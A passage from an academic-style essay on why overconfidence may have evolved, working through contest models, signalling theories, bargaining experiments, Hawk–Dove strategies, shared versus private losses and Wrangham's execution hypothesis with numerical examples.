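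These objections are less damaging to models of contests, where the modeller specifies how beliefs lead to fights. But they do show that outside such models, a false belief does not reliably produce bold action. For example, someone who underestimates a danger may see no reason to do anything about it.

### Telling the explanations apart

Although overconfidence and boldness can produce the same behaviour in one situation, they predict different behaviour when the situation changes. Suppose that a contestant of strength 10 estimates its rival's strength at 10.7, and that such estimates are typically off by 1 in either direction. The prize is worth 5, a fight costs 1 and the rival is sure to resist. Three types of contestant would all fight:

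- An overconfident contestant thinks its strength is 11 and fights any rival that seems weaker.
- A contestant with a fixed margin knows its strength is 10 and fights any rival that seems less than 1 stronger.
- A calculating contestant also knows its strength is 10, and fights if its chance of winning is above c/r, which is 20%. If errors are normally distributed and it has no other information, its chance is about 24%.

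The table shows how each would respond to payment for an accurate statement or to new information.

| Change | Overconfident | Fixed margin | Calculating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pays it to state its own strength accurately | Says 11 | Says 10 | Says 10 |
| It learns its own true strength | Retreats | Fights | Fights |
| It learns that its rival's strength is exactly 10.7 | Fights | Fights | Retreats |
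| It learns that a fight will cost 2 instead of 1 | Fights | Fights | Retreats |

Only the false-belief explanation predicts that people will still overrate themselves when they state their beliefs for money. The betting experiments by Benoît and colleagues, Hoelzl and Rustichini, and Protte do not settle whether people do this, partly because people may bet on themselves just to have control over the outcome.

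McKay and Efferson describe another way in which such tests can fail. In an experiment by Wilke and Barrett, people searching for fruit on a computer predicted whether each attempt would succeed. They earned the same amount for every correct prediction, and they tended to predict streaks. But the sequences were as random as coin tosses, so every way of guessing earned the same on average. Someone who knew this could still have predicted streaks without earning less. An experiment can reveal a false belief only if acting on it earns less than acting on the truth.

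*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) tested whether unequal costs or a biased way of thinking had more effect on people's choices. Its 670 subjects guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. Blue was twice as likely as red, and each subject got a private hint that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions both mistakes cost 6 Swiss francs, while in others wrongly guessing blue cost 12.

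By Bayes' rule, a hint of red raises the chance of red from 33% to 43%. Someone with only this hint should still guess blue if both mistakes are equally bad. If wrongly guessing blue is twice as bad, the threshold for guessing red falls from 50% to 33%, so they should guess red. The subjects did guess red much more often when one mistake was worse than the other.

The experimenters also tried to trigger a suspected bias towards seeing hidden agents behind events. Some subjects read that the experimenters would "reward" or "punish" them if the state was red, instead of that their income would rise or fall. This made no detectable difference, though the wording may have been too weak to trigger the bias. Although the subjects were guessing colours rather than judging their own abilities, the experiment confirms that people can make far more mistakes of one kind than the other because of what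 the mistakes cost, without any change in what they believe.

The accompanying model suggests that mild biases may also have limited effects on beliefs. Efferson and colleagues simulated people who misread some of the evidence as favouring one conclusion. Unless the bias was strong, their beliefs usually moved towards the truth as evidence accumulated. If self-assessment works similarly, a slightly overconfident contestant that kept losing fights should become less confident. Johnson and Fowler's contestants never do, because their bias is a fixed trait.

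A fixed bias can also outlast the conditions that made it useful. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues warn that biases suited to ancestral environments may now lead to harmful decisions, because mistakes now have different consequences. A contestant who calculated those consequences would adjust. Fox (2024) proposes that people inherit an ability to vary how much evidence they require, so that their biases reflect their own experience instead of the mistakes that harmed their ancestors.

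Jefferson cites research finding that people make less optimistic forecasts when they have better information or expect to have to justify their forecasts. She takes the effect of expecting to justify a forecast as a sign that people have a more realistic view available, since having to explain a forecast gives them no new information about the odds. She acknowledges that making an implausible forecast in front of others has disadvantages of its own. People may therefore be stating less optimistic forecasts without changing their beliefs.

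## How overconfidence sways other people

In Johnson and Fowler's model, overconfidence has no advantage over a bolder decision rule, because rivals never respond to a contestant's beliefs. But people often can't judge each other's abilities directly, so they go by how confident others seem. If people who sincerely overrate themselves are more convincing than people who only pretend, selection could favour the false belief itself.

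### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. In *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life*, Dawson and de Meza list signs that can give liars away, such as nervousness, hesitation and a strained voice. Someone who believes her own exaggeration doesn't show these signs because she has nothing to hide.

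Suppose two people who speak middling Portuguese apply for an interpreting job. One knows her limits but claims to be fluent, and she tenses up when the interviewer asks about her Portuguese. The other believes she is fluent and answers calmly. Their claims are equally false, but the second applicant is more likely to get the job.

The argument holds only if it is hard to lie convincingly. A perfect liar would do better than a self-deceiver, because she could impress the interviewer and still know not to accept work beyond her ability.

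The idea that self-deception helps people deceive others doesn't explain why listeners fail to correct for overconfidence. Sincerity shows that a speaker believes what she is saying, but not that she is right. If everyone overrates themselves by two points, a listener should conclude that someone who sincerely rates herself an eight is a six. Listeners who learned to make this correction would not be fooled.

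Ronay, Maddux and von Hippel (2022), in *The Cocksure Conundrum*, suggest why listeners might trust confidence anyway. People who know they are able have strong opinions and a relaxed, self-assured manner, and overconfident people behave in much the same way. As long as enough confident people are as able as they seem, listeners do well to trust confidence, and overconfident people benefit too. But this advantage should shrink as overconfidence spreads, because confidence then reveals less about ability. The argument therefore explains an overconfident minority better than a species in which most people overrate themselves.

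### Why confidence might remain informative

Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, propose that confidence remains evidence of ability because overconfidence does more harm to less able people. They compare confidence to a peacock's tail. A large tail is heavy and makes it harder to escape predators, so only a healthy bird can survive with one, and peahens can therefore treat it as evidence of health. Similarly, a novice driver who thinks she is an expert will probably crash, while a near-expert with the same belief probably won't.

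Suppose, for example, that a person's payoff rises by 4 for each point of ability that listeners credit her with. Overrating herself also leads her into bad decisions, which reduce her payoff by the square of her error: 1 for an error of one point, 4 for two and 9 for three. Suppose also that everyone overrates themselves by two points, and that listeners know this and subtract two.

A person whose true ability is 6 then thinks she is an 8, and listeners correctly take her for a 6. If she judged herself accurately, she would gain 4 from better decisions but lose 8 because listeners would take her for a 4. If she overrated herself by three points, she would gain 4 because listeners would take her for a 7, but lose 5 from worse decisions. Overrating herself by two points is therefore best for her, and the same is true for everyone else except people near the bottom of the scale, whom listeners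 can't mark down as far.

A person whose ability is 3 could pass for a 6 only by believing that she was an 8. She would lose 25 from this five-point error, while a real 6 with the same belief loses only 4. The less able therefore don't imitate the more able, and listeners can keep trusting the ranking. In a statement from the University of Bath, de Meza says that "self-beliefs are discounted, but unless you are overconfident, you will be underestimated."

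Nobody in this example is deceived about anyone else, but almost everyone loses 4 through bad decisions. They would all be better off if they judged themselves accurately and listeners took their self-assessments at face value. This wouldn't last, because anyone who overrated herself by a point would gain 4 and lose only 1.

Dawson and de Meza also argue that able people gain more from being seen as able, since confidence may win someone a promotion but ability determines how well she does in the new job. Their assumption that mistakes harm able people less is weaker. It seems right when everyone faces the same task, such as driving on a public road, but able people often choose harder tasks. An expert climber who slightly overrates herself may die on a mountain that a novice would never attempt.

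### Talking boldly and acting cautiously

The theory could also explain loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Dawson and de Meza think that it evolved together with overconfidence, even though overconfidence encourages people to take risks and loss aversion discourages them. In their view, loss aversion prevents some of the harm that overconfidence would do, and because people can keep their caution to themselves, it doesn't spoil the impression their confidence makes.

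If caution prevented all of the harm, however, inflated self-belief would be harmless and would no longer be evidence of ability. Dawson and de Meza reply that nobody can adjust their caution precisely enough to every situation. Suppose an entrepreneur counts losses at one and a half times their real size. She considers a venture that will gain or lose 100 and thinks it has a 60% chance of success, though the true figure is 50%. She values it at 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 0. Its true average value is also 0, so her two biases cancel out.

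Now suppose she considers a venture that will gain 400 or lose 110, and thinks its chance of success is 30% when it is really 20%. She counts losses at 1.5 times their size, so she values the venture at 0.3 × 400 − 0.7 × 165 = 4.5 and goes ahead, though it loses 8 on average. The caution that protected her from the first mistake is too weak to prevent this one.

The usual objection to models of overconfidence is that people can act boldly without false beliefs, as McKay and Efferson showed. Dawson and de Meza describe the opposite case, in which people hold false beliefs but act much less boldly than those beliefs would suggest. If Dawson and de Meza are right, a leader's confident manner may be a poor guide to whether she will start a fight.

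The theory predicts that more able people should also be more overconfident, which seems to contradict a well-known 1999 study by the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger. They gave people tests of humour, grammar and logic, asked how well they thought they had done, and found that the lowest scorers overestimated their performance the most. They concluded that people who are bad at a task often lack the skill to recognise that they are bad at it.

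Luck can produce the same pattern. Suppose a hundred people all have the ability to score 5 and expect to do so. Half are unlucky and score 3, and half are lucky and score 7. The low scorers overestimated their scores by two points and the high scorers underestimated theirs by two, even though everyone judged their ability correctly.

Dawson and de Meza therefore reanalyzed data from a large replication with several thousand participants. Sorting people by what they expected to score removes this problem but creates the opposite one, because people whose guesses happened to be too high end up in the high group. Dawson and de Meza say their method treats chance in scores and in guesses equally. They found that people with high expectations performed better but also overestimated themselves more.

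This fits the signalling theory, but it doesn't show that overconfidence evolved as a signal. People with high expectations could perform better simply because they know something about their own ability. The reanalysis also gives no evidence on whether listeners rewarded confident people, or whether those with little ability suffered for their confidence.

The theory also predicts that people should be most overconfident about qualities that others can't easily check. Dawson and de Meza use this to explain why men tend to be more overconfident than women. They argue that women looking for a partner valued status and commitment, which are hard to observe, while men valued visible signs of fertility. Ronay and colleagues make a similar argument and cite a study in which 70% of men and 30% of women overestimated their performance at work. They acknowledge that researchers have often measured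 overconfidence in traditionally masculine fields, and they expect women to be more overconfident about empathy, for instance. Until someone tests a wider range of abilities, the difference between men and women is weak support for either version of the theory.

### Effects on status and persuasion

Experiments give better evidence that confidence impresses people. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson et al., 2012) reports six studies of overconfidence and status, meaning the respect and influence that a group gives its members. In the first three, overconfidence led to higher status in both short-term and longer-term groups. To find the behaviour responsible, the fourth used a "lens analysis", which compares what overconfident people do differently with what observers treat as signs of competence. The two overlapped, so overconfident people looked competent. In the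 last two studies, a stronger desire for status made people more overconfident.

Overconfident people may gain status they don't deserve. In the 2006 wargame, the players who expected to do best tended to do worst. A group that gives such people influence may make worse decisions, but selection can still favour overconfidence if the influential member gains and the rest of the group bears the losses.

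The last two studies suggest that people become overconfident when they have a use for it. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this directly in 2019. Participants took a demanding test, and half then learned that they could earn money by convincing other people that they had done well. Before this half tried to persuade anyone, the experimenters privately asked all the participants how they had done. The half with the incentive overrated themselves more than the others did, which suggests that they had already convinced themselves.

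The experimenters then gave participants an only partly reliable hint about their performance, so chance made some more confident than others who had done equally well. The more confident participants were more persuasive face to face. The two results support both halves of Trivers's argument, that the prospect of persuading others inflates people's private beliefs and that greater confidence makes them more persuasive.

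### Bargaining over a shared prize

Confidence may also help people in a dispute, where the other side has a reason to resist. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of hint in *Absolute Versus Relative Success* to study how 298 people, mainly students, bargained over money they had earned together.

The experimenters ranked participants on a short quiz and paired those with neighbouring ranks, so that partners were about equally good. Both partners then answered 30 general-knowledge questions, and each correct answer added money to a joint prize. The experimenters multiplied the prize by a random number between 0.75 and 1.25 so that nobody could work out their partner's score from it.

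Each participant then saw a ball drawn from one of two urns. If they had outscored their partner, the urn held 15 green balls and 5 red ones. Otherwise it held 5 green and 15 red. A green ball therefore suggested that they had outscored their partner, and a red ball suggested that they hadn't, but either color was misleading a quarter of the time.

The partners had to divide the prize 70–30. First, each claimed a share and wrote a message justifying it. If both wanted the larger share, they could argue by text for three minutes. The prize then shrank to zero over 30 seconds unless one of them gave in.

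6% of pairs agreed at once. Another 36% agreed during the three minutes, and 43% agreed while the prize was shrinking, most of them as soon as the shrinking started. The remaining 15% never agreed and got nothing. The table shows participants' average results for each combination of colours that the two partners had seen.

| Own ball | Partner's ball | Own share of the money left | Own payment as a percentage of the original prize |
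|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Red | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Red | Red | 50.0% | 39.2% |
| Red | Green | 44.7% | 35.9% |
| Green | Green | 50.0% | 27.0% |

Confidence affected both how the partners divided the money and how much was left to divide. When one partner had a green ball and the other a red one, the partner with the green ball got more, though far less than 70%, because the other sometimes held out for the larger share. These pairs kept 80% of the original prize between them, while pairs with two green balls kept only 54%. Only 23 pairs had two green balls, so the exact size of this difference is uncertain.

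People who see a green ball are also more likely to have done better on the quiz, which might itself make them bargain harder. Soldà and colleagues therefore isolated the part of people's confidence that came from chance in the draw. When a participant's confidence in having outscored their partner rose by ten percentage points, their share of the remaining money rose by about two points. When the partners' combined confidence rose by ten points, the pair lost about another four percent of the original prize. The loss was nearly as large among pairs that eventually agreed, so pairs lost money through delay as well as by failing to agree.

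A rough calculation combines the two effects. On average, pairs kept about 76% of the prize, or 38% each. If one partner became ten points more confident, the pair would keep about 72%, and the confident partner would get 52% of that. She would get about 37% of the original prize and her partner 35%, so both would get less than before, but she would get more than her partner.

Whether selection favours confidence here depends on how strategies spread. If they spread according to the money they earn, the payments in the table make a Hawk–Dove game, in which people earn more by being confident against an unconfident partner and unconfident against a confident one. The two types would do equally well when about 37% of people were confident. Both would then average 38% of the prize, slightly less than the 39% they would get if nobody were confident. But if people copy whoever just beat them,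 as in the model by Bilancini and colleagues, confidence takes over completely and everyone gets 27%.

Soldà and colleagues think that people care enough about beating others for the second kind of result to be common. Their experiment shows that confidence puts people ahead of their partners, but not that evolution or imitation favors being ahead over being rich. The design also made disagreement likely and expensive. The partners couldn't split the money equally, couldn't trade one thing for another, and had little time.

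The experiment also doesn't show that confident people persuaded their partners. Confident people were more likely to write that they deserved the larger share or wouldn't back down, but accounting for these messages did not change the estimated effect of confidence. They may have held out longer, as the overconfident contestants do in Gannon and Zhang's model. Their confidence wasn't strictly an error either, because it is reasonable to believe a signal that is right three times out of four. The results therefore concern the effects of feeling superior, whether or not the feeling is justified.

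### When bluffing and overconfidence evolve together

Bluffing means exaggerating one's strength to others, and it doesn't require believing the exaggeration. Ronay and colleagues describe an example in fig wasps, whose males fight with their jaws. Some males grow jaws 50% larger than expected for their body size. They get into fewer fights than ordinary males and mate more often, but when they have to fight, they do badly and suffer more injuries.

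Li and colleagues, who added bluffing to Johnson and Fowler's contest, gave each simulated player a fixed true ability and separate levels of overconfidence and bluffing. Overconfidence raises what a player thinks its own ability is, and bluffing raises the ability that its neighbours see. A player claims the prize if

(its belief about its own ability) > (the ability its rival displays) − δ.

The number δ is the same for everyone and determines how readily players enter conflicts. Suppose a player thinks its ability is 0.9 and its rival displays 1.0. The player holds back if δ is 0 but claims the prize if δ is 0.2, because 0.9 is more than 1.0 minus 0.2. A positive δ therefore has the same effect as listeners subtracting a fixed amount from every boast.

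The loser of a fight is punished with probability p. Punishment cuts the loser's overconfidence and bluffing to the lowest levels in the population. Unpunished players may copy one or both traits from a neighbour that earned more.

Without punishment, the players who bluffed least disappeared first. Once all the remaining players were bluffing heavily, the more overconfident ones did better because their rivals' displays didn't scare them off. In the end the whole population was both boastful and overconfident. Overconfidence here protects players from other people's bluffs, a use that Trivers didn't have in mind, although discounting those bluffs would protect them just as well.

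With punishment, the population never settled on one type. Some players had low levels of both traits, while others bluffed heavily and were moderately overconfident. Bluffing always reached a higher level than overconfidence and was harder to get rid of. When every loser faced punishment and players were very ready to fight, overconfidence almost vanished, but bluffing survived among players with eight or sixteen neighbours. Li and colleagues explain that bluffing benefits players directly by making rivals back down, whereas overconfidence can lead them into fights they lose.

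Stronger players ended up more boastful and more overconfident than weaker ones because they won more of their fights and so escaped punishment more often. Dawson and de Meza's theory predicts the same pattern for a similar reason, that exaggeration is more dangerous for the weak. In the simulations, however, punishment fell less reliably on the weak when players had more neighbours.

Punishment in this model is unusual because an exposed player loses no income and simply becomes modest. Any loser can be punished, even one that barely exaggerated. In real groups, exposure changes what other people think of the boaster, and whether it discourages boasting depends on how much they hold the boasting against her.

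### What happens when others find out

In a 2013 paper, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore studied how groups treat overconfident members once everyone knows how well they really performed. They expected that these members might then lose the status they had gained earlier. Instead, the groups revised their opinion of the overconfident members' ability but still gave them higher status than others.

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, found that whether overconfidence is a liability depends on how people express their confidence. Participants judged possible collaborators or advisers who seemed either overconfident or cautious, some through their words and others through their manner. The participants then learned how these candidates had performed.

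At first, participants preferred the confident candidates, whether they made confident statements or only looked confident. After learning the truth, participants thought less of candidates who had made overconfident statements than of cautious ones. But candidates who had only looked confident remained the most trusted and desirable choice, according to Mendoza College of Business' *Research* (2018).

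Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. If someone says she will finish in the top tenth and then comes in the bottom half, everyone can see that she was wrong, whereas sitting up straight and speaking firmly makes no specific claim. Consistent with this explanation, a confident manner did harm candidates when it clearly referred to a claim that participants could check.

Words can be vague too, as in Kenneth Adelman's prediction that the American invasion of Iraq would be a "cakewalk", an example from Meikle reported by Medical Xpress (2018). Meikle points out that even one death would be grounds for disputing this forecast, whereas forecasts about wars usually leave some room for excuses afterwards.

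The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In both, confidence helps at first, and exposure doesn't always undo the benefit. Tenney and colleagues add that exposure does undo it when the overconfident person has said something definite enough to be wrong. Selection should then favour people who seem sure of themselves but avoid precise predictions, and people who can collect the benefits before anyone checks. Ronay and colleagues argue that life in ancestral groups kept overconfidence within limits, and that this is harder in modern organisations, where people move around more and are harder to hold to account.

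Forgiving listeners also create a problem for the signalling theory. If being exposed as overconfident ruined people's reputations, it would hurt the less able most, because they have more to hide, and confidence would be better evidence of ability. But if listeners forgive anyone with a confident manner, the less able can imitate that manner at little risk to their reputations. Only the harm from their own bad decisions then discourages them, and it does so less when other people bear some of it.

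## When caution wins

Losses can reverse the advantage of boldness in a contest if they are large enough and fall only on the contestant whose conduct caused them. Losses that fall equally on bold and cautious contestants leave the bold exactly as far ahead as before, even if those losses ruin everyone.

### Private losses

Suppose two stags fight over a group of females, and either may later die from an infected wound. In Johnson and Fowler's model, this amounts to a probability q of a further loss, L, for each contestant in a fight. Each side's average loss from fighting rises from c to c + qL.

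The earlier thresholds still apply to this higher cost. Suppose the prize is worth 2, c is 1, L is 10, and the error about the rival takes only two values. Overconfidence is the only stable outcome when 2/(1 + 10q) is above 3/2, which means q is below about 3.3%. Underconfidence takes over only when 2/(1 + 10q) is below 1/3, which means q is above 50%.

Underconfidence takes so long to win because fights become rarer as it spreads. If assessment errors are as large as typical differences in strength (ε = 1), an overconfident contestant fights in 48% of contests against overconfident rivals. Against underconfident rivals, it fights in only 12% and takes the prize unopposed in another 62%. A danger that comes only from fighting therefore does little harm to a few overconfident contestants in a cautious population.

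Other dangers don't depend on a rival. A stag that crosses thin ice to reach the females can drown even if no other stag is there. If every claim carries this risk, contested or not, the expected payoff from claiming falls by a further qL.

In an overconfident population, an extra claim is then worth r − c/2 − qL against a slightly weaker rival and −c − qL against a slightly stronger one. The sum of these values is positive only if q is below 2.5%. In an underconfident population, the corresponding values are r − qL and (r − c)/2 − qL, and their sum is negative if q is above 12.5%. If q is above 20%, a prize isn't worth claiming even when no rival claims it.

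| Chance of the further loss, q | Overconfident share if only fights are dangerous | Overconfident share if every claim is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 90% | 75% |
| 10% | 67% | 25% |
| 15% | 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 20% | 0% |

The rest of the population is underconfident. Accurate contestants can also persist in part of this range. When ε is 1 and only fights are dangerous, an initially unbiased population can stay unbiased if q is between about 12% and 26%.

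Overconfidence can also persist long after it starts to harm the population. With ε at 1 and no further danger, overconfident and underconfident populations both average 0.523, so any danger from fighting leaves the overconfident one worse off. When q is 3%, the overconfident population's average falls to 0.380, but overconfidence is still the only stable outcome.

These figures assume that winners and losers face the same danger. Johnson and Fowler also simulated fights that harmed the winner less, using normally distributed errors. When the winner suffered only a fifth of the loser's harm, the r/c threshold above which overconfidence prevailed fell from about 0.7 to 0.45. In the example, q would have to reach about 34% instead of 19% before selection favoured underconfidence.

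Whether caution wins also depends on how strategies spread. When contestants copy whoever has just beaten them, as in the model by Bilancini and colleagues, harm that occurs only when two Hawks fight never slows the Hawks' spread. A risk that comes with every claim to the prize can stop it. If a Hawk claiming a prize worth V has a probability q of losing L, it averages V − qL against a Dove, while the Dove gets nothing. With V = 4 and L = 10, Doves gain ground once q is above 40%.

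### Shared losses

The equation for the spread of Hawks, known as the replicator equation, also shows why shared losses don't have this effect. If bold contestants make up a share x of the population and average f_B, while cautious ones average f_C, the bold share grows at the rate

x(1 − x)(f_B − f_C).

If everyone also loses D, the difference in payoffs becomes

(f_B − D) − (f_C − D) = f_B − f_C.

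D cancels however large it is, even if it grows with the number of bold contestants, as long as everyone loses the same amount.

Suppose farmers who clear their land by hand harvest 10 each, while those who burn it harvest 11. Some fires escape and damage every farm equally, reducing each harvest by 10x, where x is the share of farmers who burn. If nobody burns, everyone gets 10. But a farmer who burns always gets 1 more than one who doesn't, so burning spreads until everyone burns and gets only 1.

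In a valley with five farms, a farmer who thought it through might keep clearing by hand. Burning would add 1 to her harvest but raise x by a fifth, which would reduce every farm's harvest by 2, including her own. But if farmers copy whoever has the bigger harvest, burning spreads even in this valley.

Shared losses can even speed up the spread of boldness if a strategy's growth depends on the ratio between payoffs, as it does when animals leave offspring in proportion to the food they get. The first farmer to burn gets 11 while the others get 10, an advantage of 10%. When 90% of farmers burn, those who burn get 2 and the others get 1, an advantage of 100%.

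Whether burning spreads as a practice depends on how unequally the loss falls. Fires that do more damage on the farm where they start discourage burning, because the farmer who lit them bears the extra loss. But if the farmers who burn live upwind and escape the damage, their fires help the practice spread by ruining everybody else.

Shared losses can favour caution if they are confined to separate groups. Suppose there are two valleys with ten farms each, and two farmers set fires in the first valley and eight in the second. Fires don't spread between the valleys, and the number of farms in the next generation is proportional to the harvest.

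| | Harvest per farm, by hand | Harvest per farm, burning | New farms, by hand | New farms, burning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First valley (2 of 10 burn) | 8 | 9 | 64 | 18 |
| Second valley (8 of 10 burn) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 24 |

Burning becomes more common in both valleys, rising from 20% to 22% in the first and from 80% to 86% in the second. But it falls from 50% to 38% overall, because the careful valley produces many more farms. This is group selection, in which some groups outgrow others.

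The effect lasts only if groups continue to differ. If the valleys never exchange farmers, burning eventually takes over each of them. If all the farmers mix and then settle at random in large valleys, every valley has about the same share of burners, so none has an advantage. If fires can spread everywhere, there is only one group. Biologists call it "evolutionary suicide" when selection drives a whole population to extinction this way.

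### Better assessment of rivals

Contestants fight less when fighting does more harm or when they have better information about each other. Johnson and Fowler point out that contestants who could assess each other perfectly would never fight, because the weaker one would always give way. In their simulations, fights became more common as assessment errors increased and as the prize became more valuable relative to the harm from fighting.

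Even imperfect information helps, because the stable bias shrinks with ε. With a prize of 2 and a fight that costs each side 1, reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 cuts the share of contests that end in a fight from 48% to 8% and raises the average payoff in an overconfident population from 0.523 to 0.921.

The ability to assess rivals can also spread by itself. In the population with an ε of 1, a mutant that always knew who was stronger would have an average payoff of 0.761, compared with 0.523 for everyone else. It would still do better than the others if the ability reduced its payoff by anything less than 0.238 per contest. Once everyone had the ability, the average payoff would be 1, and a mutant with the old errors and overconfidence would get only 0.761.

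In practice, rivals often have reasons to hide their weaknesses, so good information may be hard to get. Even good information prevents only fights that result from misjudging a rival. A state that knows exactly how strong its neighbour is may still be wrong about how much damage a new weapon will do.

### Strategies that show restraint

Contestants can limit fighting in other ways than by always giving way. Three strategies have been important in work on the Hawk–Dove game:

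- An Assessor fights if it is the stronger contestant and otherwise behaves like a Dove.
- A Bourgeois fights for what it already owns and otherwise behaves like a Dove.
- A Retaliator behaves like a Dove unless its opponent attacks, in which case it fights back.

All three strategies avoid fights with their own kind, so each averages V/2 in a population of its own. A mutant Hawk's payoff depends on which strategy it meets. Suppose each contestant is stronger half the time and the owner half the time.

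A Hawk wins V from a weaker Assessor but loses C to a stronger one, so it averages (V − C)/2. It gets the same against Retaliators, which always fight back and win half the time. Against a Bourgeois, a Hawk gets V without a fight when it owns the prize and has to fight when it doesn't, so it averages V/2 + (V − C)/4.

The table uses the earlier example, in which an injury reduces the payoff by 10. In the last column, a single newcomer joins a population of 40% Hawks and 60% Doves, where both types have an average payoff of 1.2.

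| Strategy | Mutant Hawk's payoff if the prize is 4 (the others average 2) | Mutant Hawk's payoff if the prize is 12 (the others average 6) | Newcomer's payoff among Hawks and Doves, prize 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | −3 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Bourgeois | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| Retaliator | −3 | 1 | 0 |

The Assessor strategy does best. It spreads easily among Hawks and Doves, and it keeps Hawks out even when the value of the prize exceeds the harm from an injury, because only Hawks that attack stronger rivals get injured.

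But the Assessors' advantage depends on good judgement. Suppose each Assessor is wrong about who is stronger with probability m, independently of its opponent. A mutant Hawk then does better than the Assessors if V/C is above (1 − m)²/m. If Assessors are wrong 10% of the time, Hawks can invade only if the prize is worth more than 8.1 times the cost of an injury. If they are wrong 25% of the time, the threshold falls to 2.25 times.

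Contestants playing Bourgeois need to know who owns the prize, but not who is stronger. The strategy keeps Hawks out if an injury lowers fitness more than the prize raises it. In the population of Hawks and Doves, Bourgeois contestants do no better than anyone else at first, but they gain an advantage once there are enough of them to meet each other. The opposite rule, under which owners always give way, would prevent fights just as well. Both rules depend on the two sides agreeing which of them is the owner, and two states with a border dispute often can't agree on that.

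The Bourgeois strategy can't stop Hawks from spreading when contestants copy whoever has just beaten them. As Bilancini and colleagues explain, a Bourgeois owner has no advantage in a fight with a Hawk, and a Bourgeois that isn't the owner loses the prize to the Hawk.

Retaliators only need to notice when they are attacked, but they can't establish themselves among Hawks and Doves. They get into damaging fights with Hawks and get no more from Doves than another Dove would. A population of Retaliators can also become vulnerable to Hawks, because Doves do equally well in it and can become more common by chance. With a prize of 4, Hawks can invade once more than 71% of the population are Doves.

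Retaliators also have to carry out their threats. A contestant that considered only the current fight would retreat, because fighting back yields −3 on average and retreating yields 0. Gannon and Zhang's overconfident contestants don't have this problem, because they expect to win.

### Coalitions against aggressors

Weak contestants can together punish an aggressor that none of them could face alone. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (2021), the primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that such coalitions made humans less aggressive. He builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's "execution hypothesis", in which bullied men formed alliances and killed the domineering men in their own groups. Once they could safely kill the strongest man, they could kill anyone, so a reputation for bullying or selfishness became dangerous.

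A bully who is executed loses all the children he could still have had. Suppose that bullying gains a man one extra child, and that he could otherwise expect four more. Selection then works against bullying if groups execute more than a quarter of bullies. Like the thin ice, this danger doesn't depend on whether his immediate rival resists.

Wrangham thinks executions selected against reactive aggression, or lashing out in a confrontation. They did not select against proactive, or planned, aggression, since the executions themselves were planned killings. Planning kept the risk to the killers low, because men who had agreed on a victim could ambush him before he could fight back or gather allies.

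Chimpanzees also attack members of their own groups, but this doesn't discourage bullies. Wrangham examined Boehm's collection of 13 gang attacks on males. In the five where observers saw the beginning, the victim had usually joined his attackers himself, which suggests they hadn't hunted him down. The male who led the attack always became or remained the dominant male. Wrangham's explanation is that chimpanzees can't agree on a victim in advance because they lack language.

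The evidence that humans became less aggressive is indirect. From about 300,000 years ago, human faces became shorter, teeth became smaller, and men's and women's bones became more alike. Similar changes occur in domesticated animals, which people have bred for tameness. Genetic comparisons with Neanderthals also suggest that humans became less aggressive. But a comparison of skull injuries found about the same rate, 5%, in Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, and Wrangham calls the direct evidence inconclusive.

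Even if aggression declined, executions may not have been the cause. Del Savio and Mameli (2020), in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, quote Wrangham's admission that nobody can measure how common executions were in the distant past. They argue that groups could have controlled bullies by shunning them. Wrangham replies that nobody has shown that shunning works without the threat of death, and that a shunned bully can live to take revenge.

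There are many other explanations. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, reviewed nine, including women's preference for less aggressive men. In 2026, *Swearing as a catalyst of technological development* attributed the decline to changes in foraging and climate, among other things. Wrangham argues that an explanation has to show why a dominant man couldn't take whatever advantages others gained from being peaceful. This is reasonable, but his own account is also incomplete. He assumes that subordinates always benefit from killing a selfish leader if they can do it at little risk to themselves, and he acknowledges that nobody seems to have modelled when this is true.

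Records of more recent societies give the hypothesis limited support. In *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (2023), Garfield, Ringen and colleagues, including Wrangham, searched documents on 131 largely non-industrial societies and found evidence of execution as a punishment in 34% of them. The offences they looked for were adultery, rape, cowardice in war and breaches of religious or food rules, so the study doesn't show how often groups killed bullies.

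Executions were somewhat more common in societies with social classes, while egalitarian societies relied more on damaging people's reputations. This doesn't fit well with the idea that executions created equality among men. However, Garfield and colleagues also found a moderate link between executions and the absence of food storage, which is typical of nomadic hunter-gatherers. Documents may also omit punishments that a society used.

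In *Group selection in every way except using the words*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson raises a more theoretical objection. If a few men kill a bully, everyone in the group benefits, including those who took no part. Like a shared loss, this shared benefit doesn't change how the killers fare relative to the bystanders. Any risk the killers took puts them at a disadvantage, and even if they took none, selection within the group would not favour them.

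Wilson concludes that Wrangham's account works only if groups that control their bullies outcompete groups that don't, even though Wrangham rejects group selection. The objection is strongest if every member of the group benefits equally from a bully's death. If the killers gain more than the bystanders, for example by taking the dead man's food or mates, selection within the group can favour them. Wilson himself describes a model in which selfish individuals punish other selfish ones, and what they gain from selfishness in effect makes up for what they lose by punishing.

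### Why private losses have to come early

A coalition can't restrain a bully who has already killed or driven out everyone who might have joined it. Other private losses also favour caution only if they occur while cautious contestants remain to benefit.

Suppose 100 companies run toll bridges, and one stops inspecting its bridges to save money. A severe storm would destroy every uninspected bridge and leave the others standing. The loss is private, because it falls only on companies that skip inspections, but it hits all such companies at once.

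Until a storm comes, the savings help the careless company to expand, and others copy it or go out of business. If its payoff is higher by s per year, the replicator equation implies that the ratio of careless to careful companies, x/(1 − x), grows in proportion to e^(st) after t years. The number of years it takes for the careless share to rise from x₀ to x₁ is therefore

(1/s) × ln[x₁(1 − x₀)/(x₀(1 − x₁))].

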